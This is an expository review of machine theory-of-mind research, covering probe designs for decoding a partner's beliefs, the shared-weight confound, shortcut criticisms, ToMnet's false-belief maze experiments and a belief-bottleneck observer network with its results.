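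A partner can also infer an object's location without seeing the object. Suppose it last saw the object at A, then returns and finds A empty. If B and C seem equally likely, it should assign each a probability of 0.5, and if it then finds B empty, it should be certain of C. The last-seen rule gives A in both cases. A probe trained to output a single location would miss the even split between B and C, so the labels should be probabilities. Probabilities also distinguish ignorance from error. *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs* notes that an uninformed person choosing between two containers will find the target half the time, while a misinformed one will always fail. In that study, 18-month-olds pointed to the target more often for a misinformed partner than for an uninformed one.

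Sometimes the observer gets only indirect evidence of what the partner has seen. In *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* (Király, Oláh and Kovács, 2023), an experimenter put two toys in two boxes and left the room, and a colleague then swapped the toys. Some infants then went next door and found the experimenter looking into the room through a one-way mirror, while others found her reading a book with the mirror covered. When she came back, she pointed to a box and asked for the toy in it. If she had missed the swap, the toy she meant was now in the other box. Of the infants who had found her at the mirror, 13 of 15 chose the box she pointed to, compared with 2 of 17 who had found her reading.

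This rules out the explanation that infants equate being in the room with seeing. It is weaker evidence against the last-seen rule, since infants could apply that rule after correcting their record of what she saw. Király and colleagues also acknowledge disputes over whether earlier findings of this kind replicate, although their own control groups reproduced one of them.

Testimony is a clearer test because what the partner has seen can stay the same. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019) showed 60 infants a woman who put a ball in a box and then left. A second woman moved the ball to a cup. When the first woman returned, the second told her "The ball is in the cup!" in front of half the infants, and only "The ball and the cup!" in front of the other half. After the full statement, infants looked longer when the first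 woman reached into the box, as though they expected her to try the cup. After the incomplete one, they looked longer when she reached into the cup. The last-seen rule predicts the box in both cases, and a rule that people search wherever someone has just mentioned predicts the cup in both, so neither explains both results.

False testimony would make the test stricter. If someone tells the partner that the object is at D, where it has never been, neither the agent's memory of the object nor the partner's record of seeing it includes D. An extra rule about trusting what others say could still produce the right answer. To make such a rule less likely to work, researchers can fit the probe only on trials where partners see objects move, then test it on trials where partners hear about the move. If the same probe works, the network probably stores what partners learn from both sources in a common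 form, like the single internal code that Whiten proposed for animals.

Steele and colleagues found something similar in language models. They compared beliefs that a text states outright with beliefs that a reader has to infer from what a character saw. In models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, the part of the activations that controlled answers about one kind of belief also controlled answers about the other, with 74–97% of its usual effect. A stated belief is an easier case than testimony, though, because a character might not believe what they are told.

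### Partners that share the agent's weights

Researchers who train cooperative agents often use one network for all of them, as in a 2026 experiment with agents in a corridor. The agents share weights, but each has its own observations and internal state. Agent i's activations are then f(history of i), and its partner j's are f(history of j). If both have seen the same things, i's own belief is also j's belief, including any errors that come from f. Because an agent with shared weights may simply make the same peculiar errors as its partner, a probe that predicts those errors is not the good evidence it would normally be that the agent has learned about that partner.

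Researchers can detect a probe that reads i's own belief by testing it on trials in which the two agents have seen different things. These trials can't distinguish an agent with a separate model of j from one that works out what it would itself believe if it had seen only what j saw. Because j is a copy of i, the second method gives the right answer even if i has learned nothing about how other agents think. Researchers could therefore conclude that i represents j's belief, but not that it has a separate model of j or would understand a partner with different weights.

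A partner whose hearing is less accurate than the agent's can reveal whether the agent models the partner separately or uses itself as the model. Suppose an agent trained on the tiger game hears growls correctly 85% of the time and has played with its partner long enough to learn that the partner hears them correctly only 70% of the time. Both start with a 0.5 probability that the tiger is on the left, and the agent can tell that its partner heard a growl on the left. The partner should now believe "left" with probability 0.70. If a probe for the partner's belief decodes 0.85, the agent is probably using itself as the model. For this test to work, ignoring the difference in accuracy must reduce the agent's reward, since otherwise the agent has no reason to represent it.

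Simulation theorists, such as the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, would not treat this as a failure to represent others. They hold that people often understand someone by imagining themselves in that person's situation and attributing their own response to that person. An experiment by Senju and colleagues, described in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, fits this idea. Some 18-month-olds tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on one that looked identical but that they could see through. When an actor later wore such a blindfold while a puppet removed an object, only the infants who had worn the opaque one expected the actor to act on a false belief. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) applies a related idea to a deep-learning model.

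To simulate its partner in this sense, the agent still has to set aside what it alone knows. It will choose the box if it reports its own belief as Sally's, but the basket if it imagines having been out of the room. Shared weights therefore confound the claim that an agent has learned a distinct model of its partner, but not the claim that it somehow represents the partner's belief.

### Shortcuts in trained agents

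In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that deep networks are likely to solve theory-of-mind tasks by shortcuts, which are decision rules that score well without using the process the researchers had in mind. Networks can learn these shortcuts because training rewards only the score. People may need theory of mind for a task that a network can solve another way, and Aru and colleagues think no task unambiguously requires it. They also point out that children don't acquire theory of mind by repeatedly practising the Sally-Anne test.

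One of their examples is the simulated chimpanzee competition that Aru and Vicente had taken as evidence of basic perspective-taking. They now say the subordinate agent could succeed by using the positions of both agents and the food, along with the direction the dominant agent faced. ToMnet could use positions and distances, agents in repeated games could copy their opponent's last move, and agents that have to cover landmarks could rely on the starting layout. Even Hanabi, a cooperative card game, contains statistical regularities that players could exploit.

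Aru and colleagues state that they are not claiming the agents in these studies used the shortcuts. But the scores don't rule shortcuts out, so scores alone can't show that the agents have the ability being tested. The food example also shows how hard it can be to tell a shortcut from the ability it imitates. In an unchanging environment, the right combination of positions and direction determines what the dominant agent can see. A shortcut based on that combination would fail only when something new affects visibility, such as an unfamiliar barrier.

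Aru and colleagues suggest training agents in open-ended environments with many cooperative and competitive tasks, and giving them built-in tendencies like infants' preference for faces. Human ratings and explanations could also guide the agents' learning. Greater variety should make narrow shortcuts less useful, but it also makes it harder to tell which regularities an agent has found. They therefore recommend looking inside the network with linear probes, then removing the component that seems responsible and checking whether the agent can still do the task. If it can, it either used a shortcut or didn't need that component. If it can't, the component mattered, but it might hold only the location the agent itself remembers, since removing that could hurt performance just as much. Removing the component can show that the agent needs a partner's belief only after matched trials have established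 what the component contains.

### An adequate probe experiment

An adequate experiment would use four or more locations and assign their roles at random in each episode. The agent would see every move of the object, while one or two partners came and went. The researchers would calculate each partner's belief, as a probability distribution, from what that partner had seen and heard. They would then fit a linear probe for the partner's belief on a balanced mix of true and false beliefs, using only episodes in which partners learned by watching. They would also fit probes for the object's current and earlier locations and for the agent's own belief, plus the usual baselines from raw inputs and an untrained network.

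The main result would be the share of matched false-belief pairs in which the probe got both versions right. The researchers would then test the same probe, without refitting it, on copies, empty boxes and true and false testimony. If the agents shared weights, the researchers would also give the agent partners that have different weights and weigh evidence differently, let it learn how those partners respond, and then repeat the tests.

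## ToMnet: an observer network that predicts mistaken agents

Much of the later work on observer networks builds on ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues developed at DeepMind. ToMnet observes one agent at a time moving around a small maze. Its input covers the whole maze, including the parts the agent can't see, so if it correctly predicts what a mistaken agent will do, it hasn't done so by making the same mistake.

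### How ToMnet forms a prediction

The mazes are 11-by-11 grids with a few walls and coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Agents differ in which object they seek and how far they can see. ToMnet is given neither and has to infer both from what the agent does. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat this as a meta-learning problem: the network trains on many agents so that it can predict what a new one will do from a few observations. It does this with three smaller networks.

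The character net looks for lasting traits. It reads the agent's trajectories from past episodes, which list the state of the maze and the agent's action at every step. It converts each trajectory τⱼ into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

In the false-belief experiments ToMnet sees four past episodes, and e_char has eight numbers.

The mental state net covers the current episode. To make a forecast at step t, it reads everything up to the step before, along with e_char:

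e_mental = g(τ₀:ₜ₋₁, e_char)

Its output has 32 numbers for each cell of the maze, so it can hold information about particular places, such as where an object was when the agent passed it.

The prediction net combines e_char and e_mental with the current state of the maze, x_t. It gives a probability for each of the five possible actions and, for each object, the probability that the agent will consume it before the episode ends. It also predicts how the agent will divide its remaining time among the cells. The technical name for this third forecast is the successor representation:

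SR(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ I(agent is in cell s at step t + k)

Here I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the values add up to one. The discount γ sets how much weight later visits get. ToMnet makes one forecast for each of three values of γ: 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. With γ = 0.5, a visit ten steps from now counts about a thousandth as much as a visit now, and with γ = 0.99 it counts about 90% as much.

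Training penalizes ToMnet for giving a low probability to what the agent actually did. For the next action the penalty, or loss, is

L_action = −log π̂(a_t | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

where π̂ is the predicted probability of the agent's actual action a_t. The loss for consumption has the same form, and the loss for the successor representation compares the predicted distribution over cells with the one the agent went on to produce. All three have equal weight, and none of them refers to beliefs. Training uses 2 million batches of 16 agents, which gives the 32 million samples mentioned earlier. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, whom Mao and colleagues cite, calculated that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months.

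To find out what each part of ToMnet contributes, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions with parts removed. They also took the full network and shuffled the embeddings within a batch, so that it predicted one agent's actions using e_char or e_mental from another. The agents were a mix of blind agents, agents with sight but no memory, and agents with both. The losses below are for agents that were not used in training. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that ToMnet gave to the correct actions.

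| Version of ToMnet | Loss on next action | Typical probability of correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither character nor mental state net | 1.12 | 33% |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 38% |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both | 0.73 | 48% |
| Both, with another agent's e_mental | 1.20 | 30% |
| Both, with another agent's e_char | 1.69 | 18% |

The full network uses both embeddings. With the wrong e_mental it does worse than a network that has neither embedding, and with the wrong e_char it does worse than the 20% expected from guessing. But these drops in performance alone don't show that e_mental contains anything like a belief, because it could be useful for many other reasons, such as showing which way the agent has been exploring.

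### Moving objects out of an agent's sight

In the false-belief experiment, an agent earns one point for reaching a subgoal and another for then consuming whichever of four objects it prefers. Consuming any of the other three earns nothing and ends the episode. An agent may therefore see its preferred object, leave it to reach the subgoal, and come back. When the agent steps on the subgoal, the four objects instantly change places at random with probability 0.1.

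Agents in the main experiment see two cells in each direction, a 5×5 square. If a swap happens entirely outside that square, the agent observes exactly what it would have observed without a swap, so it behaves as if nothing had moved. It should still allow for a swap, since it trained in mazes where swaps occur. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, its object stays in place in a quarter of swaps, so an ideal agent would give the old location a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. Like Sally's belief that her marble is in the basket, the agent's belief is reasonable but sometimes false.

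Rabinowitz and colleagues trained these agents by reinforcement learning, each for over 100 million steps. The agents were neural networks with an LSTM, a component that carries memory from one step to the next. From 33 training runs for each design, the researchers kept the 20 agents that earned the most reward, using ten to train ToMnet and ten to test it. They then rearranged the colours in each agent's input to produce four versions with different preferences, which gave 40 training agents and 40 held-out ones. The held-out agents therefore come from ten separately trained networks, all produced by the same training recipe as those ToMnet learned from. Success with them shows that ToMnet can generalize to new individuals, but is little evidence that it can generalize to agents of a different kind.

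ToMnet's design also affects how hard the task is. When objects are swapped, ToMnet gets their old and new layouts through separate inputs, because the mental state net receives the steps before the swap and the prediction net receives the state just after it. ToMnet still has to learn which layout will guide the agent's next move, and that depends on what the agent could see.

### What ToMnet predicted

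Rabinowitz and colleagues first built a version of the Sally-Anne test by hand. They made an agent that prefers the blue object walk past it and on to the subgoal, and then measured how likely the agent was to turn back to the left, where it had seen the object. Turning left is the best move if there has been no swap. The effect of a swap is the relative fall in this probability:

Δ = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap)

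If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, Δ would be 75%. By lengthening the path to the subgoal, the researchers could put the object's original location out of view. A swap made the agents much less likely to turn back when that location was at most two cells away, but had no effect on them when it was farther away. ToMnet's forecasts followed the same pattern, even though it saw every swap.

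A hand-built path might be unusually easy, so the researchers also used ordinary test mazes. They let agents play until they reached the subgoal and kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. They then continued each episode twice, once with a swap and once without, and compared the agent's action probabilities in the two cases. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

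D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D_JS is 0 if a swap changes nothing. It reaches its maximum, which is 1 when the logarithms are in base 2, if the agent would never do the same thing in both cases. Rabinowitz and colleagues preferred it to KL alone, which varied more in their data because it reacts strongly when one of the distributions gives an outcome almost no probability.

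The agents' next action often changed when the swap was within two cells and did not change when the swap was out of view. ToMnet predicted a larger change for nearby swaps than for distant ones, but it also predicted some change for swaps just outside the agent's view, which could not affect the agent. All the agents in this experiment had the same field of view, so uncertainty about how far an agent could see does not explain this error. ToMnet's predictions depended partly on information that it could see but the agent could not.

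ToMnet also correctly predicted that an unseen swap would change the agent's path later. Agents that came back and found the wrong object went looking for the right one.

In another experiment, ToMnet had to predict the behavior of agents with fields of view from 3×3 to 9×9, inferring each agent's range from its past episodes. A 9×9 agent can see a swap three cells away but a 3×3 agent can't, and ToMnet predicted different effects for the two. A soft boundary is partly justified here, because agents with 7×7 and 9×9 views behave very similarly, and ToMnet barely distinguished between them when it had to compress its information about each agent. A swap exactly four cells away can affect only the 9×9 agent, so an observer that is unsure which kind of agent it is watching should predict something in between.

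Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, repeated the swap test with their own implementation of ToMnet. Their actors had to fetch a key and take it to a door of the same colour, and the doors could swap places in the meantime. ToMnet's predictions of how much a swap would affect an actor's future path had a correlation with the actual effects of 0.93 for actors with a 3×3 view and 0.85 for those with a 9×9 view. Their own model, which lets the actor's traits set some of the prediction network's weights, scored slightly higher throughout, at 0.94 and 0.86. A correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size, because a network that always predicted half the true effect would score 1.

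The divergence curves are also limited because they measure how much a forecast changes after a swap, not whether the forecast is right. A network that predicted "up" in every situation would have the correct D_JS of zero for all distant swaps.

A lack of response also doesn't always mean that an agent has a false belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe an agent with a 5×5 view whose preferred object suddenly appeared in the cell above it. The agent's probability of moving up rose only slightly at first, but it changed course on the next step. Agents with a 3×3 view reacted more strongly to swaps right next to them. The researchers suggest that these agents have more reason to react at once because a single step can take the object out of sight, while an agent with a wider view can wait.

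### Training without swaps

A common criticism of such tests is that networks are trained on the same situation they will face in the test. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) uses the mirror test to illustrate this problem. The test checks whether someone with a red dot on their forehead recognises themselves in a mirror. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The engineer then wrongly concludes that either the robot recognises its reflection or the test doesn't work for people, when a test can be informative about people without being informative about a machine built to pass it.

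Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin make this criticism of ToMnet in a paper that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) included in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. They built an open-source variant, ToMnet-N, which predicts one action at a time and trains on more varied mazes. It predicted trajectories accurately in a false-belief test, which they attribute mainly to pattern recognition because about 10% of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. However, they report no measurements that distinguish pattern recognition from inference about beliefs, and ToMnet-N lacks the original's mental state net, the part that matters most here.

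Rabinowitz and colleagues had already tested the original ToMnet for this kind of dependence on training. They trained another ToMnet on the same agents, in mazes where every object stayed in place until an agent consumed it, and then gave it the natural test with swaps. Its curves looked much the same as before. The agents had trained with swaps, but this ToMnet's training data contained none, so it can't have memorized how agents respond to them.

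Rabinowitz and colleagues think the implicit understanding of false beliefs they see in ToMnet can come simply from watching competent agents with only a partial view of their surroundings. They don't attribute it to any special feature of the network.

This could plausibly happen because agents in swap-free mazes, though never misled by a move, often don't know where an object is. An agent that hasn't found the blue object explores, while one that has seen it and reached the subgoal goes back to it. To predict both, ToMnet needs to track which objects the agent has seen. If it stores their locations in the same record, that record will still contain the old location after a swap, and ToMnet will correctly predict that the agent returns there.

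ToMnet may instead have learned to ignore whatever is far from the agent. Distant parts of a maze usually have little influence on the next move of an agent that can see only two cells ahead, so ToMnet's forecast of that move may barely depend on them. Rearranging distant objects would then barely change the forecast, and the curve would be flat at long distances even if ToMnet had no information about where the agent expects to find its object.

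The results from mixed populations rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that ToMnet applies the same radius to every agent. But ToMnet could have learned a separate radius for each agent from that agent's past behaviour. In these mazes, an agent sees everything within its square and nothing beyond it, so distance alone determines what each agent can see.

ToMnet's long-range forecasts also seem to count against the explanation that it ignored everything far away. Those forecasts changed after distant swaps, and ToMnet predicted that agents would eventually correct their mistakes. But it could have made these predictions without representing the mistake or its correction. In swap-free training, agents usually end up at their preferred object, wherever the current state of the maze shows it to be. A network that learned this would predict that the agent ends up at the object's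 new location.

The two explanations make different predictions about an agent that turns back towards an object it can no longer see. If ToMnet has a record of what the agent has seen, it should assign turning back a high probability after a distant swap, and a lower one if the agent had never seen the object. If ToMnet only ignores distant objects, its forecast should be the same in both cases. The hand-built test measures turning back, but Rabinowitz and colleagues compared training with and without swaps on the natural mazes. There they measured divergence and included only agents that had seen their object. Their result shows that ToMnet doesn't need training on mistaken agents to get these curves right. It doesn't settle whether ToMnet predicts where a mistaken agent will go or only that a distant swap won't affect the agent's next step.

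If the record exists, it may be no richer than the one in Apperly and Butterfill's minimal theory of mind.

### Predicting what agents report

The beliefs ToMnet attributes to an agent can't be read directly from its predictions of the agent's behaviour, especially beliefs about objects the agent has no immediate use for. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained a version with a belief head, using labels they got from the agents.

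Each agent had an extra output connected to its LSTM. At every step, this output gave a probability distribution for each of the five objects (the four that could end the episode and the subgoal) over the maze's 121 cells and a 122nd option, that the object was absent. During the agent's own training, the researchers penalized it for differences between this distribution and the object's true location. Since the agent could see only part of the maze, it could at best estimate the location from what it had observed so far. The reported locations changed when a swap happened in view but stayed the same when it happened out of view, and in that case the agent reported a false belief.

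ToMnet's belief head has the same format, and its loss for each object is

L_belief = −Σₛ b(s) log b̂(s)

where b is the agent's report and b̂ is ToMnet's prediction of it. ToMnet saw the reports as labels in training, but at test time it had to predict them from the agent's movements and the state of the maze. It learned to do so for agents with different fields of view. It correctly predicted that a visible swap would change an agent's report and a hidden one would not, and that a 9×9 agent would update its report over a longer range than a 3×3 agent. The boundary was soft again. In an appendix, the researchers compare these belief curves too with those of a ToMnet trained without swaps, and again find that swaps in training make little difference.

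An agent's policy and its reported beliefs are separate outputs of the same LSTM, and the policy doesn't use the report, so changing a report from one cell to another would not change where the agent goes. The report is therefore something like a probe that the researchers trained together with the agent.

But training the report did affect the agent, because the penalty for inaccurate reports also adjusted the LSTM's weights and pushed its hidden state towards tracking where objects are. The policy uses this state too, so the belief task may have made the agents better at returning to remembered places. Rabinowitz and colleagues used the task when training all their reinforcement learning agents, including those in the experiments where ToMnet predicted only behaviour. Agents trained without it might remember objects less reliably, so ToMnet's success doesn't show that it could learn the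 same thing from them.

The belief head also requires access to another agent's internal reports, which Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic outside a simulation. They suggest that people may learn partly from their own mental states, which they can partly access. They add that nobody could predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world, so a practical system would need a way to query particular beliefs.

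Learning to predict beliefs may do little to improve predictions of behaviour. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* compares two versions of an observer network, one of which also learned to predict beliefs. That version predicted behaviour better by at most just under two percentage points, 69.45% against 67.57%, after training on 25 maps. The advantage was statistically reliable, but it peaked in the middle of training and was smaller with more data. This is what one would expect if behaviour itself provides most of the information needed to predict it.

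### When the observer can't see everything

ToMnet always receives the location of every object, so it only has to work out what the agent has missed. An observer in the real world would miss things too. Rabinowitz and colleagues name this as a limitation, and *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* takes it up with a harder test, a three-room maze in which the observer sees only the room the actor is in.

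The actor begins in a room with keys, passes through a room with balls that serve as distractions, and reaches a room with a box. The box's colour shows which key the actor needs. The keys may change places while the actor walks back. When the actor re-enters the key room, the observer has to predict the actor's path. The observer can now see where the keys are, but it has to remember their original places and the box's colour.

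The researchers compared a reimplemented ToMnet with their own network, ToMMY, which stores past events separately and retrieves those relevant to the current situation. They measured how far each predicted path diverged from the actual one, which avoids rewarding forecasts that stay the same but are wrong. ToMMY's predictions were closer to the actual paths, and its retrieval weights were high for the two events that matter, the first visit to the key room and the visit to the box room. The researchers attribute ToMnet's weaker results to compressing an actor's history into a single vector, which loses details from the distant past. If they are right, ToMnet's success in the original mazes looks less like a general ability to handle false beliefs, since it depended on an episode simple enough to compress.

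### ToMnet and the five tests

**Observation.** ToMnet does best on this test. Its predictions of behaviour and reported beliefs both depend on whether the agent could see the swap, but because the boundary is soft, its predictions sometimes assume knowledge the agent can't have. The last-seen rule would also produce this pattern.

**Updating.** The test is whether ToMnet correctly predicts how an agent revises its beliefs. In an early experiment with agents that moved at random, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet came close to ideal Bayesian inference about each agent's habits, but that result concerns how ToMnet revises its own expectations. Researchers could check its predictions of the agent's beliefs because the belief head outputs probabilities. When an agent reaches the subgoal and can't see its object, the probability the agent gives to the object's old location should drop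 to 0.925, whether or not there was a swap. Comparing swap and no-swap episodes would miss this drop because it is the same in both.

The swaps also allow a stricter test. All four objects change places at once, so an agent can learn about an object it can't see from one it can. Suppose an agent remembers a blue object far away and a green one near the subgoal. When it reaches the subgoal, it sees an orange object where the green one was. There must have been a swap, and the other three objects could be in any order in the three remaining cells, so the probability that the blue object is still in its old place falls from 0.925 to 1/3. The last-seen rule would leave it at 0.925. Rabinowitz and colleagues grouped swaps by distance, which doesn't isolate these cases. The agents may not draw this inference, but their reports would show whether they do, and ToMnet would have to match those reports.

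There is some evidence that ToMnet represents an agent's preferences separately from its field of view. When the researchers limited how much information e_char could carry, two of its dimensions represented the field of view and another three the preferred object. The four preferences were arranged in the same way for every field of view, except for blind agents, whose behaviour can't reveal a preference. This is more compact than a separate forecast for every combination of preference and field of view. But ToMnet trained on every such combination, so its accuracy on held-out agents doesn't show that it could predict agents that have a new combination of familiar preference and field of view.

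**Separation.** ToMnet usually distinguishes the agent's belief from the maze's actual state when the agent misses a swap. However, objects move only once, so the agent's false belief always matches the object's previous location. ToMnet can therefore succeed by storing the previous layout and using it whenever the swap was out of the agent's range. Ruling this out would require episodes with two moves, like those described earlier.

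**Decisions.** ToMnet makes no decisions, so researchers could only test whether editing its internal state changes its forecasts in the right way. Shuffling e_mental comes closest, but it replaces everything the network has gathered about the current episode, and the forecasts get worse. No experiment changed only the believed location that ToMnet attributes to an agent. Editing the belief head's output wouldn't change the other predictions, because they don't depend on it.

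Nguyen and colleagues connected observer networks to an assistant that helped actors whose door had moved after they picked up the key. With ToMnet's predictions, the assistant got more actors to their goal than reached it without help. In the simplest version, the assistant compares the actor's probable next action with the best action for its probable goal, and steps in if they differ. This requires predicting the actor's action and goal, but not its belief. To test whether predicting the belief makes a difference, researchers need a network whose predictions of behaviour pass through a belief variable that they can edit.

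## Networks trained to represent other agents' beliefs explicitly

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built an observer network that predicts where an agent is going. It bases the prediction on the agent's path so far and two lists of numbers, one for what the agent believes and one for what it wants. Researchers can overwrite either list and see how the prediction changes.

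### Inferring which places an agent believes are closed

The observed agents are simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Every destination is open, but an agent may wrongly believe that some are closed. For each trip, the agent picks a category according to its fixed preferences, then a destination in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. Its belief b is a list of 24 entries, with 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed".

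The simulator assigns these beliefs and never changes them during a trip, so the experiment tests whether a network can infer a fixed false belief from an agent's choices. For instance, someone who used to eat at one café but now always goes to another may think the first one has closed. Unlike Sally, the agents haven't missed an event, so the experiment can't test whether the network tracks what an agent sees or how the agent revises its beliefs.

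The network has three encoders, which convert trips into short lists of numbers. One reads ten of the agent's other trips (z_d), one reads five recent trips (z_r), and one reads the current path so far (z_τ). A desire head, a belief head and a goal head then compute

π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d)

b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b)

ĝ = softmax(MLP([π̂, b̂, z_τ]))

Square brackets join lists end to end, W and c are learned weights and constants, and MLP is a small neural network. The functions softmax and σ turn scores into probabilities. The output π̂ estimates how much the agent prefers each destination, b̂ gives the probability that the agent believes each one is open, and ĝ gives the probability that each one is the goal of the current trip. The goal head doesn't receive z_d or z_r, so anything it uses from the agent's history has to pass through the 48 numbers of π̂ and b̂, which are the network's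 bottleneck.

The simulator supplies the correct preferences, beliefs and goals as training labels, and the total loss is

L = L_goal + L_desire + 5 L_belief

L_belief weights mistakes about places the agent believes are closed five times as heavily as other mistakes, because these places are rare.

A network trained on all these labels might predict goals better just because it had more to learn from. Doering and colleagues therefore built a control with the same encoders, heads, labels and losses, but without the bottleneck. Its goal head computes

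ĝ = softmax(MLP([z_d, z_r, z_τ]))

In the control, as in ToMnet, the predicted beliefs are a side output that the other predictions don't use.

### Goal accuracy

Doering and colleagues trained the networks on 2,040 trips by 15 agents, using eight patterns of belief, then tested them on two new patterns. The table shows how often each method's top choice was the actual destination.

| Method | Familiar agents, half the path | Familiar agents, full path | New agents, half the path | New agents, full path |
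|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 34.38% | 51.87% | 37.99% | 55.90% |
| Control with the same labels | 28.47% | 43.61% | 28.82% | 44.86% |
| Same encoders, no belief or desire labels | 26.32% | 41.25% | 28.26% | 41.53% |
| Current path only | 25.83% | 42.50% | 27.50% | 43.82% |
| Bayesian method | 33.96% | 94.38% | 39.79% | 94.17% |

The labels alone improved accuracy by one to three points, and the bottleneck added another six to eleven. But the Bayesian method in the last row does not represent beliefs. It combines how often the agent has visited each destination with how directly the current path leads there, and after half the path it does about as well as the bottleneck network. By the end of the path it does far better, because the agent has reached its destination. The neural networks average over all the steps of the path, so the last step has less influence.

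The bottleneck's lead also depends on the training runs. In a robustness check with five random seeds, the control scored 25.3% on the familiar patterns and the bottleneck scored 19.6%. When agents believed more places were closed, both scored about 30%. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck keeps accuracy competitive while making beliefs and desires editable.

### The belief head against constant guesses

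The belief head gets 76.1% of the 24 entries right, which is worse than answering "open" every time. No agent believes that more than five places are closed, so always answering "open" is right for at least 19 of the 24 entries, or 79%. In the eight training patterns, agents believe that 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 places are closed, an average of 3.25. If the patterns are equally common, always answering "open" is right 86.5% of the time.

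The head falls below this partly by design. With a fivefold penalty for missing a closed place, its best policy is to answer "closed" whenever the probability is above one in six. Doering and colleagues therefore prefer a different measure, the F1 score for closed places:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of places the belief head correctly marks closed, FP the number it wrongly marks closed, and FN the number of closed places it misses. Marking every place open would score zero. The head scores 33.3% on validation data, which Doering and colleagues take as evidence that it distinguishes closed places from open ones.

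An F1 of zero is a very weak baseline, though. Guessing "all closed" instead marks all 3.25 closed places correctly and the other 20.75 wrongly, which gives an F1 of 6.5 / (6.5 + 20.75), or 23.9%. The belief head scores about nine points higher.

A slightly better constant guess beats the belief head. Agents believe two of the study places closed in three of the eight patterns, and seven other places closed in two. A network that marked these nine places closed and the rest open for every agent would find 20 of the 26 closed entries across the eight patterns, miss 6 and wrongly mark 52. Its F1 would be 40 / 98, or 40.8%. The head would learn this same guess from its weighted loss if it ignored the agents' behaviour, because these nine are the only places that are closed more than one time in six. The head's F1 peaked at 40.4% early in training before falling to 33.3%, and was 39.0% on test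 trips. It could have reached any of these scores without inferring anything about an individual agent.

There is some evidence that it did. For each combination of agent and place, Doering and colleagues compared the head's output when the agent believed the place was closed with its output when the agent believed it was open. A constant guess would produce no difference. The difference was in the right direction for most groups of places, but it was close to zero for places the agent had visited one to three times in training, and it didn't grow steadily with more visits.

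They also trained a version in which agents could believe up to 12 places closed, to test whether the head had been trained on too few examples of closed places. F1 on test trips rose from 39.0% to 52.4%, and they attribute the earlier weakness largely to the scarcity of closed places. But F1 tends to rise when closed places are more common. At the new rate of 29.8%, guessing "closed" for every place scores 45.9%, so the head's lead over that guess shrank from about 15 points to 6.5.

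### Editing a believed closure

To test whether the goal head uses the beliefs, Doering and colleagues stopped trips halfway and changed b̂, marking the agent's actual destination closed and the three others in its category open. They left the preferences and the path unchanged, and used trips where the destination was one of the agent's three favourites. In the simulator, an agent never goes to a place it believes closed, so a goal head that had learned this rule would move all of that destination's probability to the three alternatives.

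The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change after the edit | Familiar agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Edited destination, by trip | −1.47 (−2.24 to −0.74) | −2.40 (−2.99 to −1.83) |
| Three alternatives together, by trip | +0.61 (0.07 to 1.21) | +0.55 (0.04 to 1.10) |
| Edited destination, by agent | −1.22 (−2.59 to 0.13) | −2.33 (−3.38 to −1.30) |
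| Three alternatives together, by agent | +0.54 (−0.09 to 1.25) | +0.50 (−0.40 to 1.41) |

The first two rows treat the 206 trips by familiar agents and the 237 by new agents as independent. The last two average over each agent's trips first, which is safer because the trips come from only 15 agents in each group. With this averaging, the only clear effect is the drop for new agents (p = 0.0006). The drop for familiar agents is borderline (p = 0.052), and neither group shows a reliable shift towards the alternatives.

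Doering and colleagues expected the edit to matter more early in a trip, when the path reveals less. For familiar agents, the drop shrank from 2.0 points after a quarter of the path to 1.5 after half and 1.0 after three quarters, but rose to 1.7 at the end. For new agents, it stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 throughout.

Editing desires had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced a familiar agent's preferences with an equal preference for the four places in another category, the probability of that category rose by 34 points on average. The network can therefore respond strongly to an edited channel, so the weak response to belief edits isn't a general failure of the method.

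A stricter test compares the edited network with the simulator. The researchers gave a simulated agent the same edited belief, let it choose a new destination, and checked whether the edited network's top choice matched. It did in 8.9% of cases for familiar agents and 8.2% for new ones. The simulated agent's choice was among the network's top five in 37.2% and 35.1% of cases, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. The network did better than chance but usually missed the simulated agent's choice. The new destination is always one of the three others in the category, so a random guess among those three would be right a third of the time.

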